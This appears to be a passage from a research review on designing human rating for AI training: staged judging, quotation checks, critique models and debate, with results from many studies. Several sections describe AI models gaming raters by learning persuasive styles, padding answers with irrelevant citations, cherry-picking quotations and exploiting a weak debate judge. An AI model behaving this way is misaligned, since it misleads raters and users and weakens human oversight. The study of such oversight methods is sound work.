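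Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions, and the researchers found no evidence that the style of explanation much affected how well confidence matched accuracy. The neutral version most clearly increased how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). The increase with the mildly persuasive version fell just short of significance, and the effect tapered off with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. A model trained on ratings would presumably also settle on whatever style raises its ratings, and that style need not be overtly persuasive.

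In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and such feedback helped people discount a bad adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Raters usually get no such feedback, so explanations may mislead them more.

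### Judging before seeing the model's answer

In staged rating, raters first give their own answer. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three versions that made them decide first, wait 30 seconds or press a button before seeing the advice.

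When the advice was wrong, people followed it in picking the ingredient 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48 per cent of the time under the three forcing designs combined. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient despite wrong advice from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI managed 49 per cent, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (56 per cent without forcing and 57 per cent with it), which implies that people did about five points worse with forcing when the advice was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their results do not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

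The developer's choice of which judgment to keep also matters. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 150 people read witness testimony about three criminal cases and judged the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave an assessment, which contradicted the testimony in the third case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who judged it afterwards.

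The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could keep or change their verdict. Only 43.2 per cent of them now gave the right verdict, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent at the same step in the other group. Only ten of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict, while 32 chose "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result: after seeing the AI's assessments, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first were right on all three misleading cases, against 29.5 per cent of the others. A protocol that collected an independent judgment but used the final one for training would lose most of the benefit of having people judge first.

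People who judge independently also lose any help the AI would have given them. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 35.1 per cent of people who judged first were right on both cases where the AI was right, compared with 63.2 per cent of people who saw its assessment first. The difference was not significant in the second experiment, which used clearer testimony.

Trials with professionals suggest that the order matters less, or differently, when the AI is good. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis afterwards. They took no longer overall. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, yet seeing its output from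 the start improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they also followed its mistakes.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 physicians consulted a language model either from the outset or after writing down their own assessment. Those who consulted it from the outset scored 85 per cent on average, compared with 82 per cent for the others, and spent 631 seconds per case, compared with 688. Neither difference was significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The model on its own did at least as well as the physicians, so they stood to gain more from its advice than they would lose from its errors.

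Cognitive forcing sometimes fails even to protect people from bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a test with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their evidence and their confidence before software shows them the model's output. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first view. The radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests that entrenchment is a real risk.

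The risk is easier to manage in rating than in a clinic, because nobody has to act on the verdict at once. If a rater's own answer differs from the model's, the developer can set the item aside for a slower check instead of forcing the rater to settle it. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, with a third party resolving disagreements between the person and the AI. The larger drawback is that raters have to solve the problem themselves. That takes a minute for the question about the car, far longer for a question about a long passage, and isn't possible when the problem is beyond the rater's ability.

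### When the reasoning is the output

All of these designs depend on the output containing an answer that a rater can judge apart from its justification. Mathematical proofs and programs have no such answer, so hiding the reasoning would leave the rater with nothing to rate. When the task is to prove a theorem, everyone already knows the conclusion should be that the theorem is true, and the model contributes only the steps. Similarly, a user who asks for a program needs the code itself, not a statement that the problem is solvable.

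Raters of proofs and code therefore have to see the reasoning, but the developer can still hide the model's commentary on it, such as a summary of why the approach works, an assurance that the model has checked every case, or a description of what the code does. A rater can write down what a program should return for a few inputs, then run it, before reading the model's description. If a proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step, and the rater only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem.

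Even where a separate answer exists, rating it alone can reward bad reasoning. A model that always averages the two speeds will be right whenever the car spends equal time at each, and rating only the answer will reinforce the method that wrongly gives 45 km/h when the distances are equal. Varied questions expose some faulty methods, because these eventually give a wrong answer, but that does not help a student or patient who needs a sound explanation of a particular answer. If people will rely on the explanation, raters who can follow the steps and have time to check them should rate it separately.

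## Give raters evidence they can check

Hiding an argument keeps it from persuading raters but leaves them with only what they already know. A developer can give them evidence from outside the model that they can compare with the answer. Even plain links can help. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources to open. An exact quotation saves raters from searching a whole web page for the relevant sentence.

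### From quotation to verdict

The developer requires the model to attach a quotation and a link to each factual claim. Each claim then goes through three steps:

1. Software opens the source and searches it for the quoted words. If they aren't there, it removes the quotation.
2. A rater sees the claim next to the quotation and the text around it, and marks whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
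3. The developer counts the claim as unsupported unless the rater found support for it. A claim that never had a quotation fails automatically.

Without the last rule, a model could avoid failed checks by citing less. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, an AI judge applies a similar rule and gives a zero to any claim that needs a citation but lacks one. The judge exempts introductions, transitions and summaries of claims already cited. Human raters need to apply the same exemption, or models will learn to add references to sentences nobody doubts.

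The approach dates from the first models that could search the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to browse and save passages as it went, so that raters could judge its accuracy without doing their own research. Raters could record several judgements about each pair of answers, but training used only their overall preference, which combined how well the evidence supported an answer with everything else they liked about it.

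Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had raters judge separately whether an answer from DeepMind's GopherCite model was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any other information or knew it to be false. Software restricted GopherCite's quotations to exact text from the source. The model met both standards on 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that asked for explanations. When it declined the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent.

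Software that checks quotations has to ignore differences that don't change the wording. For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked three AI tools for a supporting quotation from each of 102 articles on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Their script ignored spacing, hyphenation and line numbers, and searched the page the tool had cited before the rest of the article. It found every quotation from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's NotebookLM had changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations.

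The software also needs access to the source. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, could retrieve only 58 per cent of the web addresses that ten models cited, partly because some sites block automated visitors. The developer should therefore save a copy of each source when the model reads it. Otherwise genuine quotations will fail the check, and raters will reject supported claims.

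### Three questions about every citation

A citation can fail in three ways, and each needs its own check. In the examples below, a hypothetical model cites sources for its answer to the question about the car.

| Question | Who can answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quotation exist? | Software | The cited textbook doesn't contain the quoted sentence |
| Does it support the claim? | A rater who reads the passage | The textbook explains how to find the midpoint of two numbers, which isn't how to average speeds over equal distances |
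| Is the source reliable and fairly chosen? | A rater who knows the subject or can look further | A forum post really does give 45 km/h as the answer |

The share of citations that fail the first check varies by field and model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 per cent of cited web addresses were invented. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), Jeong tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that 0.7 per cent of 4,863 citations did not lead to a source.

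Many more citations fail the second check. An AI judge found that 15.9 per cent of the working citations in Jeong's test pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim, though a judge from a different model family found 10.6 per cent. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that wrote research reports. The leading models' links worked at least 94 per cent of the time and led to a relevant page at least 80 per cent of the time, but only 39 to 77 per cent of their cited claims passed a check against the page. An AI judge made these decisions too. The software also assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which may have caused some unfair failures.

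A tool can quote an article exactly and still misread it. Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked their three tools to distinguish articles that discussed the Spanish plume substantively from those that only mentioned it. All three recognised the 18 substantive articles, but they classified 40 to 79 per cent of the 84 passing mentions as substantive too. A rater who saw only a genuine quotation containing the right phrase could easily make the same mistake.

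For the third question, Seo and colleagues judged whether each type of source suited the subject. Under their scheme, a personal blog might be a suitable source for cooking but not for medicine. Of 761,495 citations, 27.1 per cent came from unsuitable types of source, and 30.6 per cent misrepresented what the source said. The two problems were largely unrelated. About a fifth of all citations failed only because the source was unsuitable, so a rater who checked only whether the source supported the claim would have passed them.

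The choice of check can reverse a ranking of models. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3 per cent of citations but used unsuitable ones in only 8.0 per cent. For Claude Haiku the figures were 12.3 and 30.1 per cent. These judgements also came from an AI model, although it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample. The scheme also scores the type of publication, so it would miss a bad paper in a good journal. In a similar example from Al Kalbani and colleagues, an AI-written review described the Spanish plume as moist air, an error that several of the published articles contain.

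A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. In one of Jeong's examples, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a Covid vaccine and named the right trial, but its reference led to a study of eye disease. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims were supported by a source other than the one cited, or by a page the model had found but never cited. Marking all these claims wrong would raise the false rejection rate. It is better to record "unsupported" and "incorrect" separately, and to withhold reward from unsupported claims without training the model to treat them as false.

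### What raters do with quotations, reasoning and verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested the effect of giving raters evidence. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users, and asked raters whether each sentence was accurate. The raters came from the recruitment site Prolific and were not selected for fact-checking skill. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

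The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. Software checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs that failed the software's checks, and used the share of remaining runs that agreed as its confidence. Its majority verdict was right on 87.7 per cent of sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters without assistance.

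A developer with a fact-checker this good might let it judge the sentences where its confidence is high and send people only the rest. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less. It was right on 60.5 per cent of them, which is worse than unassisted raters, so its help could easily have made raters less accurate.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, worked in parallel. One group had no assistance. Eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, ranging from search results alone to everything including its confidence. The last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the web. These are the clearest results for the 280 sentences:

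| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

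(The "about 45%" follows from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3 per cent for unassisted raters, but the appendix gives 67.3 per cent, which is the figure that fits the results in the last two columns.)

Quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters in this group never saw its verdict, and a search can turn up useful passages even if the fact-checker then misreads them. Adding the reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy by about 7 more points when the fact-checker was right but lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with search results and quotations alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

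Raters followed wrong verdicts even though the researchers had told them in several places that the output could be misleading. In some versions of the study, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their ratings right, but they still followed wrong verdicts.

The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from wrong verdicts. The overall gain from quotations was six points (p = 0.023), but a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of assistance with the unassisted group would require a p-value below about 0.006. In the versions with a bonus, the gain was 3.5 points and not significant. The fall in accuracy when raters saw wrong verdicts with reasoning was significant (p < 0.001).

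The gain also disappeared in a later wave of experiments with raters from the same pool. Unassisted raters now judged 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences correctly. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004). The obvious explanation is that raters had become more practised, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a developer who finds that quotations help new raters should repeat the test once those raters have some experience.

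Two features of the study limit what it shows about rating for training. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the fact-checker was right, so the results do not show how many false sentences raters accepted. More importantly, the evidence came from a separate fact-checker rather than the model that wrote the answers. The fact-checker looked for passages on both sides, and the researchers had not trained it to win these raters' approval. A model that is rewarded when raters accept its answer has an incentive to choose supporting quotations differently.

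### Citation padding

Models can gain approval by adding citations, even ones that don't support their claims. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an AI model checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations predicted winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

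These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other attractive features. But an experiment suggests that citations can raise trust by themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate how far they trusted its short answers. The researchers assigned people to see no citations, one or five, with links that were either relevant or taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

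People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, which seems to conflict with the votes in Search Arena. The tasks may explain the difference, because someone rating a single answer may only need to see that it has a source, whereas someone comparing two answers can see that one has more citations.

More research doesn't necessarily make a model's citations more reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use tools such as web search before writing a report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that passed the fact check fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 per cent. At every limit, more than 92 per cent of links worked and more than 92 per cent of the pages were relevant, so a rater who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

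A developer can remove the reward for padding by scoring two proportions instead of letting raters form an impression of the list:

- coverage = claims with a supporting passage ÷ claims that need one
- relevance = passages that support their claim ÷ all passages supplied

Suppose an answer makes five claims and supports three of them with one good quotation each. Its coverage is 60 per cent and its relevance is 100 per cent. If the model adds seven irrelevant quotations, the answer looks more thoroughly researched, but coverage stays at 60 per cent and relevance falls to 30 per cent.

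A model can still raise coverage by adding easy claims. Adding five well-sourced statements of common knowledge to our answer would raise its coverage from 60 to 80 per cent, even if one of the two unsupported claims was the one that answered the question. The developer should therefore mark the claims that the answer depends on and reject the output if any of them lacks support.

### True quotations that mislead

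Selective quotation is harder to catch because the quotation itself can pass every check. Suppose a model writes that a drug relieves back pain and quotes a sentence from a respected medical review reporting that patients who took it had less pain after a week. According to the review's next sentence, by the third month they were no better off than patients who took a placebo. The quotation is exact, appears to support the claim, and comes from a reliable source.

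Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model trained to convince raters could cherry-pick references. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Training on approval increases this risk, as Wen and colleagues found when it led to better-chosen quotations.

Whole answers can be selective in the same way. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked AI research agents about debated issues and counted an answer as one-sided if it gave no points for one of the sides. By this measure, 55 per cent of answers from GPT-5's research mode were one-sided, as were 95 per cent of those from Microsoft's Copilot. Raters could find every sentence of such an answer supported and still be misled about the issue.

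The simplest defence is to show the paragraph around each quotation, which would expose the problem with the drug. If the contrary evidence is on another page or in another study, that isn't enough, and the developer needs a search that the answering model does not control. A separate system can look for passages that contradict each important claim and show the best ones beside the model's own quotation. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that research agents should point out contradictions rather than play them down.

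The question should change too. Raters who are asked "Does this passage support the claim?" can easily approve the sentence about the drug. They have to consider what the quotation leaves out if they are asked instead, "Would someone who had read all of this evidence accept the claim as worded?" That question needs more judgement, so raters will probably disagree about it more often.

### How often people check, and what it costs

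People rarely look at sources unless a task requires it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 per cent. Even that figure overstates how often people read the sources, because the researchers counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. People who checked trusted the answer less, perhaps because they were already suspicious.

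A rating protocol can show raters the passage and ask them to highlight the words that support the claim before they submit a verdict, since it can't rely on them to check the passage out of curiosity. If they can't find any, the interface records the claim as unsupported.

Every kind of assistance slowed raters in the DeepMind study. Search results alone slowed them most, probably because of the amount of text, and quotations also added a good deal of time. Raters in a follow-up who saw both search results and quotations completed 14.8 ratings an hour, or about four minutes per sentence. Unassisted raters in the first wave completed 25.2 an hour, but many of their sentences were easier, so the comparison overstates how much the evidence slowed raters.

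Checking an answer with ten factual sentences takes 40 minutes at four minutes a sentence, and costs about $17 at the $25 an hour that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues paid their annotators. Their audit needed about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supported a statement. Even at two minutes per judgement, human annotators would have taken about 2,700 hours and cost about $67,000, so the researchers used an AI judge. Its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators on a sample of 100.

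Developers can reduce the work by having raters check a random sample of claims. If two of an answer's ten claims are unsupported, checking three claims finds at least one of them 53 per cent of the time, and checking five does so 78 per cent of the time. That is too unreliable to certify a single answer, but it can work for training, because the share of supported claims in a random sample equals, on average, the share in the whole answer. The model must not be able to predict which claims raters will check, and raters should always check the claims the answer depends on.

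## Show raters critiques and opposing arguments

A rater who checks every quotation can still miss a faulty step between two true statements. To help raters catch such flaws, a developer can have a second model or a person critique the output and show the rater the critique. But a critique is also an argument, and it can persuade raters to reject a right answer just as a justification can persuade them to accept a wrong one, so the developer has to count both kinds of error.

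### Four designs

- A list of flaws. The rater sees several short criticisms beside the answer, checks each one, and keeps, edits or discards it before rating the answer.
- Comments tied to passages. The critic attaches each criticism to particular words or lines, as in a code review, and the rater checks whether that passage has the stated fault.
- Arguments for and against. The rater reads a case for the answer and a case against it (or for a rival answer), then decides.
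- A debate. Two debaters defend opposing answers over several turns and reply to each other. They can quote a source, and software marks the quotations that match it word for word. In some versions the rater can ask questions and choose when to stop.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the rater can question the adviser. That answer is wrong half the time. This setup imitates the worst case of ordinary rating, where the rater hears only from a model that may be misleading them.

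### Why a flaw is easier to confirm than to find

Suppose a critic objects to the 45 km/h answer because the car spends two hours at 30 km/h and only one at 60. A rater who would not have thought of this can confirm it in seconds. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) makes the same argument about programs, where verifying a bug is easier than finding it.

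*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which a rater can confirm by trying /safedir2. But CriticGPT also warned that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, and a rater with little security experience might not know that this was overstated.

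False criticisms can be much harder to dismiss than true ones are to confirm. A single failing case proves that a program has a bug, but a rater may have to check many cases to be sure an alleged bug doesn't exist. A critic could also attack the right answer about the car by arguing that the distances are equal, so the speeds should count equally. Seven of our ten raters found that argument convincing as a justification, and they would probably find it convincing as a critique.

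If the developer rewards a critic whenever raters agree with it, the critic learns to persuade them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which a weaker model judged debates about mathematical problems. Training the debaters on the judge's verdicts raised accuracy, but they also learned to exploit the judge.

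### Critiques of summaries and code

The main experiments on critiques date from 2022 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Current critic models should find more flaws, but the experiments are still useful for what they show about the people who read critiques.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of longer texts (about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens). Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could copy with a click and edit. The writers of some summaries had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

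People working alone found 27 per cent of these planted flaws, and people with critiques found 45 per cent. The corresponding miss rates, 73 and 55 per cent, are the experiment's closest equivalent to false acceptance rates. Critiques barely changed how long the task took, apart from the time people needed to write down the extra flaws.

The experiment provides less evidence about false rejection, because it had no set of summaries known to be flawless. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73 per cent of unaided criticisms valid, and 71 per cent of those made with help. But people with help made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. On ordinary model-written summaries, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when people had critiques, but without gold labels nobody can tell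 how much of that fall was justified.

CriticGPT followed in 2024. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, recorded the changes, and rated critiques of the altered programs. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. Contractors agreed with each other more on this than on whether a critique was complete or contained nitpicks.

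CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into programs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

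Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues made this trade adjustable. Their software searched over 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is a reward model's score for the critique, h is the number of passages it criticises, and λ sets how much extra criticisms count. Raising λ makes critiques more complete and less reliable. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for training, because finding out would take a separate round of rating and training for each one.

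On bugs that people had already caught once, people who edited the critic's draft produced critiques about as complete as the critic's own. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the critic's, but more than critiques written by people working alone.

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a contractor had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second contractor judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the first group contained only answers it had flagged. Some of the 24 per cent may also be good answers that were wrongly marked down, since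 the contractors' opinion was the only standard.

McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment with an objective standard. Contractors saw two programs for a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working program and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help. Each mistake meant both accepting the failing program and rejecting the working one, so neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate clearly changed.

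McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many programs to get a working solution and a failure that was hard to tell apart from it, but only one critique of each. A critic with more computing time might do better. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that critiques exposing more bugs will also make the final ratings more accurate.

### Why early debates failed and later ones helped

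The first experiments with opposing arguments had disappointing results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers two possible answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words, and 90 seconds to choose between them. Everyone could look at the story. Some also saw short excerpts that writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the excerpts and an argument for each answer. The excerpts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments had no clear further effect. People took a median of 54 seconds with the excerpts alone and 57 seconds with both.

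These arguments did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals. The 16 judges had performed well in a pilot and had up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time and the wrong one 17.5 per cent, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and rebuttals, they chose the right answer 72.2 per cent of the time and the wrong one 20.7 per cent. The differences were not significant. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges chose the wrong answer slightly over 13 per cent of the time with or without arguments.

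A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a much better result with questions from the same collection. The judges could not read the story at all. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software verified. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could ask questions, continue for a small points deduction, or stop. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 one-sided sessions (p = 0.04). Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and debates were about a third shorter than one-sided sessions.

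The contrast probably arises mainly because judges in the 2022 experiments could look for the answer in the story, so the arguments competed with it for their time, while judges in 2023 had only what the debaters showed them. The comparisons also differed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two advisers are better than one. No group in the 2023 experiment saw quotations alone, so the quotations could account for much of the judges' success.

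Letting each side reply probably matters too. A quarter of the mistakes in debates came when the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. But the number of turns alone doesn't explain the difference, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

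The debaters' skill is a third factor. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after one-sided advice, with no clear difference between the two. GPT-4 gave few useful quotations and defended wrong answers badly, so judges easily caught it when it argued alone for a wrong answer. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40 per cent of the time.

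Stronger models soon made better debaters. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models to debate questions from this collection, again with the story hidden from the judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report that Khan's human judges were up to 88 per cent accurate. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan's team also found that optimising debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more.

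Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. These judges were models, but the pattern matches the human experiments.

### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

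Judges in the story experiments began with no opinion. Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about Covid-19, a topic on which people often have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The judges marked a claim true or false, read arguments from either one or two GPT-4o advisers and questioned them over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. The one-adviser and two-adviser formats each had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

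Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one-sided advice. The paper's session counts also make it possible to separate the two kinds of error. In the table, "answer" means the position an adviser defends. The figures for story questions come from Michael and colleagues' experiment.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
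| Covid claims, before one-sided advice | 39% | 38% |
| Covid claims, after one-sided advice | 63% | 16% |
| Covid claims, before debate | 37% | 37% |
| Covid claims, after debate | 30% | 30% |
| Story questions, after one-sided advice | 40% | about 12% |
| Story questions, after debate | 16% | 16% |

(The "about 12%" assumes that advisers defended right and wrong answers equally often. The two debate figures in each row are equal because a judge who picks the wrong side also rejects the right one.)

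One-sided advice on Covid claims persuaded judges almost without informing them, raising their acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points and of right answers by 22. Debate reduced both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections by about 7 points compared with the judges' first verdicts.

Compared with one-sided advice, debate halved the acceptance of wrong Covid claims but nearly doubled the rejection of right ones, because every right answer now had an opponent. Overall accuracy doesn't show this second effect. If the two errors are equally harmful, these rates imply that debate leads to fewer mistakes only when more than about 30 per cent of the model's answers are wrong. For the story questions, the threshold is about 14 per cent. These thresholds are rough because the advisers in both experiments were wrong half the time, and raters might treat a more reliable model differently.

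Debate's advantage also varied with judges' views. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after one-sided advice. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which was not significant.

Carro and colleagues instead tested scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 either argued for one of two statements, as one-sided advice, or argued for both in turn, as a debate. Each side of a debate had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate takes only a few minutes to read. The 92 people who judged a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct (p = 0.028), while the 80 who received one-sided advice went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

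Changes of mind show the difference between debate and one-sided advice more clearly than the averages do. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right statement, and only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. With one-sided advice, 16 of 39 wrong verdicts became right and 18 of 41 right verdicts became wrong. Yet confidence rose most after one-sided advice, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

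This is good evidence that people can use a debate to correct themselves, but not that debate produces accurate ratings. After the debate, judges were still wrong 42 per cent of the time. They had also started 10 points below the other group, which left them more room to improve. The groups' final accuracies differed by 9 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

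Debate takes longer than other designs, although the reading itself can be brief. At the 11 minutes per judgment that Rahman's judges needed, the test of 1,540 judgments described earlier would take 282 hours instead of 77. The extra time is hard to justify for questions that raters can settle by opening a source, but it makes more sense for important answers that they cannot check any other way.

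### Who should write the critique

Models are much cheaper than contractors who need 50 minutes per program, and their critiques can also be better. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four of the researchers rated criticisms of planned behavioural experiments for importance and validity, with 3 as the best score. Two sets of model-written criticisms averaged 2.31 and 2.44, while criticisms from people who had taken part in a pilot averaged 1.53.

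*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers themselves, who are specialists, were almost always strong. Raters were not shown who wrote each critique but could often tell, so the researchers' opinion of models may have influenced the ratings.

A sensible default is to have a model draft the critique and, for high-stakes items, have a person delete the false criticisms before the rater sees it. That person needs more time or knowledge than the rater, or they will miss the same false criticisms the rater would have missed.

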